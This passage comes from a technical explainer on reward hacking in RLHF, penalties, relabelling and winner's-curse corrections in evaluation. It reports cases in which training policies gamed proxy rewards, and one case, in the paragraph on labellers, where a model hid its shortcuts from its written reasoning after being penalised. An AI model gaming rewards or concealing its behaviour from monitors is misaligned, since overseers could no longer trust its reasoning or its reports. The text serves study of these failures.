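| Traffic control | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.29 | −1.15 |
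| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −12.29 | −11.17 |
| Insulin dosing | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −74.8 | −47.6 |
| Language model responses | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.24 | 9.17 |

Training without a penalty led to reward hacking on every task. For the language model, whose true reward came from a larger reward model, the chi-squared penalty beat the KL penalty by 0.13. The KL results had a standard deviation of 0.27 across seeds, so this difference is weak evidence for chi-squared.

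Whether the penalty compared only actions or also the situations they led to mattered more. In the insulin task, the proxy reward favoured saving money on insulin. A policy that gave slightly too little each time stayed close to the base policy in its actions, yet the patient's glucose drifted far outside the healthy range. Penalizing unusual situations as well as unusual actions prevented this, and a KL penalty applied in the same way did almost as well, at −48.9. The two comparisons are equivalent for a single response to a prompt, but they can differ when a language model works through many steps with tools, because small changes can accumulate.

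The formula for λ requires *r*, which an engineer can estimate from true labels on the base policy's responses. Laidlaw and colleagues instead tried a range of strengths and reported the one with the highest true reward, so an engineer without true labels can expect somewhat worse results.

### Penalties for uncertainty

KL and chi-squared penalties treat two equally rare responses alike, even if the reward model is reliable on only one of them. An uncertainty penalty lowers the reward where the reward model seems less reliable. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, work out how large it should be. They imagine an adversary who can make the possible rewards for a response worse, but pays β times the KL divergence between the new beliefs and the original ones. In the worst case, the response is worth

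−β × log(average of e^(−reward/β)).

With a large β this is close to the mean, and as β approaches zero it approaches the lowest possible reward. If the possible rewards follow a normal distribution, it equals

mean − variance ÷ (2β).

So the multiplier on the variance, which engineers usually choose by trial, follows from β.

For the response that three reward models scored 9, 3 and 9 (mean 7, variance 8), both formulas give about 5 when β = 2. When β = 0.5, the first gives 3.5 and the second gives −1, although no model scored the response below 3. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the second for small ensembles, because a few scores give little information about the exact shape of the distribution. Even the variance estimate has a typical error of 71% with five models. They also assume that the spread of scores reflects the true uncertainty, and they use the same β for the policy's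 KL penalty and for the adversary mainly for simplicity. The work is theoretical, so it provides no evidence that their multiplier beats one chosen by trial.

*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) presents a method that needs only one reward model. The method penalizes a response whose internal features are far from those of the initial model's responses, especially in directions where those responses hardly vary.

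Training also favors bad responses that the uncertainty estimate misses. Suppose a penalty catches nine tenths of the bad responses in the running example, leaving 0.1% of all responses both bad and unpenalized. With β = 0.5, training would raise their share to about 29%. The penalty would still be well worth having, because the policy's true quality would be about 0.8 instead of −1.2. Training likewise favored errors that all members of an ensemble shared.

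### Why penalties need new labels

Penalties for distance and uncertainty provide no new information about which high scores are wrong. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proved that this limits what the penalties can guarantee when a policy is trained against an automatic check that accepts every correct response and some wrong ones.

Suppose the check accepts two kinds of response, but only one kind is correct. The training record contains the prompts, the responses and the check's verdicts, and it would be the same whichever kind was correct. If an adjustment based on this record makes wrong responses rarer in one case, it makes correct responses rarer in the other. Therefore, no method that uses only the record, including a KL penalty, can guarantee fewer wrong responses without losing correct ones.

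Correctness can also fall while the acceptance rate rises. Suppose the check accepts half of a policy's responses and 20% of those are wrong. If acceptance rises by one percentage point and the wrong share stays at 20%, correctness rises by 0.8 points. But if the wrong share also rises by more than about 1.6 points, correctness falls. The more wrong responses the check accepts, the more they influence the next update, which creates a feedback loop.

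Moya and colleagues propose auditing some of the accepted responses to find out which are correct, then adjusting the training updates accordingly. In their language model experiment, the check's reward rose while correctness fell, and the audits reversed this. Their impossibility result covers every conceivable pattern of errors, but in practice an engineer can often guess well which responses are suspect, so penalties can help without audits.

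### Relabelling the current policy's responses

The most direct way to learn about new errors is to collect labels on what the policy now writes:

1. Draw pairs of responses from the current policy.
2. Have people choose the better response in each pair.
3. Add these comparisons to the earlier ones and train a new reward model on all of them.
4. Return to the initial policy and train it against the new reward model.
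5. Repeat.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* tested this over four rounds, with a gold model in place of people and a 410-million-parameter policy. After one round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200, but after four rounds it stayed positive. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and a little overoptimization remained after the fourth.

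Part of the gain came from having more labels. But reward models trained on a fixed number of comparisons also improved considerably after the first round, so having recent labels helped too.

Returning to the initial policy also mattered. When training continued from the previous round's policy, the average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds, even with a newer reward model. Starting from a mixture of the old and new weights worked better but did not fix the most overoptimized runs. A possible reason is that feedback can hardly correct a policy once it stops producing varied responses (*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2023). If both responses in a pair share a fault, choosing between them gives no information about it.

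The same work describes a trade-off in how often to relabel. If the engineer relabels too often, training makes little use of each batch of labels, but waiting too long lets the policy reach responses on which the reward model is unreliable.

A cheaper alternative is to reuse the old labels. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) retrains the reward model during policy training and gives more weight to comparisons between responses that the current policy is likely to write. This improved results on summarization and chat tasks. The method requires knowing how likely the original policy was to write each response, and it cannot help with responses missing from the old data.

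### New labels and drilled leases

Relabelling provides information much as drilling does for an oil company that has won a lease. But relabelling takes days instead of years, and it can cover every response in a sample, whereas many leases were never drilled.

Both sources mostly cover options that were already selected, so they correct overestimates better than underestimates. A company that overestimates a tract's value is likely to win it and discover the error. Similarly, if a reward model overrates a type of response, the policy produces more responses of that type and the labellers see the problem.

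If the reward model underrates a type of response, training makes that type rarer, leaving little evidence of the error in new samples. Suppose 10% of the initial policy's responses belong to a type scored two points too low. With β = 0.5, training reduces their share to about 0.2%. A batch of 1,000 pairs from the trained policy would contain about four such responses, compared with 200 from the initial policy.

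Oil companies had some protection against this because they could learn from the tracts that rivals with higher estimates had bought. An engineer with one reward model has no rival to try the responses that the model underrates. Keeping the old labels and drawing some of each new batch from the initial policy both partly make up for this.

Labellers can also correct only the faults they see. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run, not used for any product, in which a penalty for shortcuts also affected the model's written reasoning. Terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%, and the share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. The model had adapted to the correction, as the geologists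 did when they raised their estimates after their company began to discount them, so its reasoning became a less reliable guide to what it was doing.

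## Re-estimating the winner on fresh data

An engineer who has picked the best of several checkpoints, reward models or settings still needs to know how good it is. The score used to pick it is probably too high, and correcting that score requires knowing how large the errors are. It is often simpler to measure the winner again on data that was not used to pick it. This does not improve the choice, but it gives an unbiased estimate for deciding whether to deploy the winner or keep the old version.

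### Measuring twice

Suppose ten candidates all have a true quality of zero, and each score has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the ten scores averages 1.54. If the engineer scores the winner again, with an independent error, the new score averages zero. It is as noisy as the first ten and could be 0.8 or −1.2, but it is effectively an eleventh draw from the same distribution, so it exceeds the winning score only one time in eleven.

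The engineer should report the second score alone, since averaging it with the first would leave half of the overstatement. The engineer also has to accept a disappointing second score, because rejecting the winner and remeasuring runners-up until one scores well would use the second scores for selection too.

A large overstatement does not necessarily mean a bad choice. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on randomized experiments, distinguishes overstatement from regret. In this example, regret is zero because all the candidates are equally good.

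If collecting new data is impossible, the engineer can split the existing data, choosing with one part and measuring the winner with the other. This method, called sample splitting, leads to worse choices. Suppose the candidates' true quality has a variance of 1, and scores based on all the data have an error variance of 1. The winner of ten then has an average true quality of 1.09. Choosing with half the data doubles the error variance and lowers this average to 0.89.

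An engineer who can buy more labels can avoid that loss by choosing the winner with all the existing data, then buying fresh labels for the winner's responses alone. If each of the ten candidates already has 100 labels, another 100 for the winner adds 10% to the cost.

### Corrections that reuse the original data

Statisticians have also found ways to correct the winner's estimate without collecting new data or splitting the existing data. Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2023), in *Inference on Winners*, note that the winning estimate must be higher than the runner-up's, so its possible values follow a normal curve cut off below the runner-up's estimate. They find the true value for which the observed estimate would be the median of that truncated curve. This corrected estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low, whichever candidate wins.

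The table applies this to independent scores whose errors have a standard deviation of 1.

| Winner's score | Runner-up's score | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 3.00 | 1.00 | 2.97 |
| 1.54 | 1.00 | 0.58 |
| 1.54 | 1.44 | −5.30 |

A clear winner needs almost no correction, but after a near tie the correction can be implausibly large, because a score just above the cut-off is poor evidence of how far below it the true value lies. Andrews and his co-authors therefore recommend defaulting to a hybrid method that also limits how far the estimate can move from the original score. With ten candidates and their usual settings, the limit is about 3.5 standard errors.

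They tested the methods on JOBSTART, a trial of job training for high-school dropouts at 13 sites in the United States. At the San Jose site, participants earned over $6,500 more than the control group in the third and fourth years of the study. The other sites showed little effect. The government then tried to copy the San Jose programme at 12 new sites, where participants earned $1,135 less than the control group, with a standard error of about $1,315.

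Correcting the San Jose estimate for the winner's curse changed it by at most $3, because San Jose's lead over the other sites was so large. The programme had probably worked there for reasons that the new sites could not reproduce, such as its close ties to local employers. Andrews and colleagues had to reconstruct the original standard errors, which were no longer available, but moderate mistakes in these would not change the conclusion. In simulations based on the trial, however, the estimate for the best-looking site was too high nearly 90% of the time, with a median error of almost $2,000. In the same simulations, using only half the data to choose a site lowered the true effect at the chosen site by $514, or 26%.

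The corrections assume that the estimates are roughly normal with known standard errors, and that each is right on average before selection. If a reward model overrates long answers, the second assumption fails and the corrected score will still be too high.

The analyst also has to know which candidates lost. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes how some developers privately tested several versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes, and published only the best result, leaving readers unable to work out the correction. In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the highest score by about 100 points. Even with full information, correcting the winning score doesn't establish which candidate should have won. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) found that a correction made winning scores on language-model leaderboards less inflated, but that nearly tied models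 remained hard to rank.

### How a second model can confirm a false gain

A second measurement is useful only if its errors are unrelated to the errors that influenced the choice. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) examines a common practice that often does not meet this condition. Researchers fit a model to past data, use it to decide which treatment each person should get, and then use a model again to predict how much better the new assignments would be.

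A search of ten years of the journal *Management Science* found 55 papers that reported gains from decisions optimized in this way. In 53 of them, the reported gain came from a model's predictions, and in 35 it came from the same model used to make the decisions. Many authors defended their figures by citing the model's accuracy. Only four papers evaluated the decisions with a separate model trained on held-out data.

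Even re-estimating the winner with a second model fitted to separate data may not correct the error. Suppose a drug's benefit rises steadily from 0 at no dose to 100 at 99% of the maximum dose, then drops to 0 at the maximum. A researcher with unlimited data on random doses fits a straight line that starts at zero. The line's root-mean-square error across those doses is only about 6 points, but it predicts a benefit of 99.5 at the maximum dose, so the researcher chooses that dose. A second line fitted to separate data will be the same and give the same prediction, although the true benefit at that dose is zero.

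More flexible models can fail too, because they usually shrink uncertain effects to avoid fitting noise. Suppose refugees' chances of finding work depend on their skills and not on where they live, but nearly all past refugees went to town B. The data then provide little evidence about whether skills matter everywhere or only in town B. A model that shrinks its coefficients splits the effect evenly between the two explanations. It therefore predicts that low-skilled people would do better in town A, because it estimates that skills matter only half as much there. A model trained on new data from the same source will make the same mistake.

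Bastani and colleagues then simulated the assignment of refugees to 43 American locations. They set up the simulation so that no reassignment could raise overall employment. Models trained on 33,000 simulated refugees nevertheless predicted gains of around 60%, within the 22% to 75% range reported in published work. Retraining the models on resampled data reduced the false gains for some types of model but not for others.

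If the original assignments were random, we can evaluate such decisions without a model by counting only the refugees who happened to go where the new rule would have sent them, and giving more weight to those whose placement was less likely. HedgeTune reweights labelled responses for a similar reason. In the simulation, the refugee estimates were right on average, but with 43 locations, so few refugees matched the new rule's assignments that single estimates were too noisy to be useful.

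Several of the researchers who first proposed refugee matching responded with real data. *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices* (Bansak, Paulson and colleagues, 2026) compares their original prediction, a gain of 13.2 percentage points over an employment rate of 33.7%, with three estimates based on this kind of weighting: 9.6, 10.8 and 14.2 points. They concluded that overstatement did not explain the original result. The 95% intervals were wide, though, and two of the three included zero. The real gain may well be close to the prediction, but a much smaller one is also consistent with the data.

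### Choosing with the later test in mind

A fresh measurement can be too noisy to confirm a gain even when the gain is real. To reduce this risk, Bastani and colleagues (2025) look for treatment rules with the best trade-off between expected gain and expected *z*-score, which is the gain divided by its standard error in the later test.

Suppose two groups of patients would each gain 1 unit from a new treatment. If a whole group switches, the later test will measure its gain with a standard error of 1 for the first group and 0.2 for the second. Switching only part of a group reduces its gain and standard error in proportion.

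| Share of first group switched | Share of second group switched | Total gain | Expected *z*-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 2.00 | 1.96 |
| 50% | 100% | 1.50 | 2.79 |
| 4% | 100% | 1.04 | 5.10 |

Switching everyone gives the largest gain, but the test has only about an even chance of confirming it. Switching half of the first group gives up a quarter of the gain and makes the result much easier to confirm.

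They tried the new method on a trial that had sent 680,000 pharmacy customers one of 22 text messages about flu vaccination, or none. A model trained on part of the data predicted that sending each person the most promising message would raise vaccinations by 20%. On held-out data, the increase was 3.5% and not statistically significant. The new method also achieved an increase of about 3.5%, but this one was significant at the 95% level. For about half of the people, it chose a message at random from several instead of assigning a fixed one. The model's predictions were still far too high, so the held-out test remained necessary.

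Like a KL penalty, the method keeps a new policy close to the one that produced the data. An engineer who plans to evaluate a policy by reweighting old labels has the same reason to keep it close. Collecting new labels on the policy's own responses removes this constraint.

### Labels or another judge?

Engineers often check a policy trained against one learned judge by scoring its outputs with another. This takes little effort, but judges tend to make the same errors, and training can make the problem worse. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on school mathematics problems, using the model's own verdicts on its answers as the reward. The share of answers the model accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that matched the answer key stayed near 20%.

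Judges from other developers also accepted more of the wrong answers after training. A Llama model accepted 57%, up from 48%, and a Gemma model accepted 92%, up from 76%. Even a panel that required three judges from different families to agree accepted 55%. Zhou had deliberately kept the policy from reasoning at length, which made wrong answers common. When policies could reason, the gap between the acceptance rate and true accuracy was only 9 to 13 percentage points.

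A learned judge accepted only 1.2% of wrong answers when it had to commit to its own answer before using the policy's, compared with 71.9% when the prompt merely told it to recompute the solution. A judge that solves the problem independently accepts a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake. This method works only for problems with a definite answer, so the engineer still needs human labels for essays or advice.

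### How many labels are enough?

The number of labels depends mainly on how small a drop in quality the engineer wants to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting a drop with a standard two-sided 5% test, the number of prompts per policy is about

7.85 × variance ÷ drop².

The factor 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the 5% test and 0.84 from the 80% chance. If the old and new policies answer different prompts, the variance is the sum of *p*(1 − *p*) for the two policies, where *p* is each policy's accuracy. If both answer the same prompts, the variance is the share of prompts that exactly one of them gets right, minus drop². *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a more general formula for the second case that allows several answers per prompt.

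The table assumes that the old policy is right 80% of the time and that exactly one of the two policies is right on 20% of shared prompts.

| Drop in accuracy | Different prompts | Same prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 290 | 150 |
| 5 points | 1,090 | 620 |
| 2 points | 6,510 | 3,920 |
| 1 point | 25,600 | 15,700 |

Using the same prompts saves at least about 40% of the labels, but detecting a drop half as large still takes roughly four times as many. *evalci* (2026), which presents software for such comparisons, notes that a two-point difference on a few thousand items is often within the noise. In one public comparison of several models, a third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks were not statistically significant after correction.

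If people compare the two policies' responses directly, detecting a fall in the new policy's win rate from 50% to 45% takes about 780 comparisons. Mistaken labels increase all these sample sizes. If 10% of correctness labels are wrong at random, a five-point drop looks like a four-point drop, and detecting it when each policy is tested on different prompts takes about 1,970 prompts per policy instead of 1,090.

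### When the test set stops being fresh

A test set stops being fresh once the engineer uses it to make a choice. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) had Qwen language models repeatedly rewrite their own instructions, and kept a rewrite if it scored better on a fixed set of questions. After the first round, most rewrites made the instructions worse. The final score exceeded accuracy on held-out questions by 13 to 20 percentage points when the fixed set had 16 questions, and by 1 to 5 points when it had 256.

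Scoring the first and last instructions on 64 new questions removed the average overstatement of the gain, but individual estimates were still off by about 6 points. This is roughly the error expected from the variance in the table, since the square root of 0.2 ÷ 64 is 5.6%. Hu and Tang also tried stricter rules for accepting rewrites, including one that confirmed each winner on the other half of the questions. None reliably produced better final instructions than keeping whichever instruction scored higher.

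Reusing a test set is less harmful when the developer only wants to know whether an update beats the current winner. The winner's old score is inflated, so the update needs a higher score to beat it. In the example with ten equal candidates, a new candidate that is truly 1 unit better would average 1.00 on the same scale, below the winner's recorded 1.54. *When the Winner's Curse Protects* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, a test on the reused set approves false upgrades no more often than its stated error rate. The developer must have prepared the update without using that set, and each answer must be simply right or wrong. However, the test may reject real improvements, and the winner's score is still too high to report.
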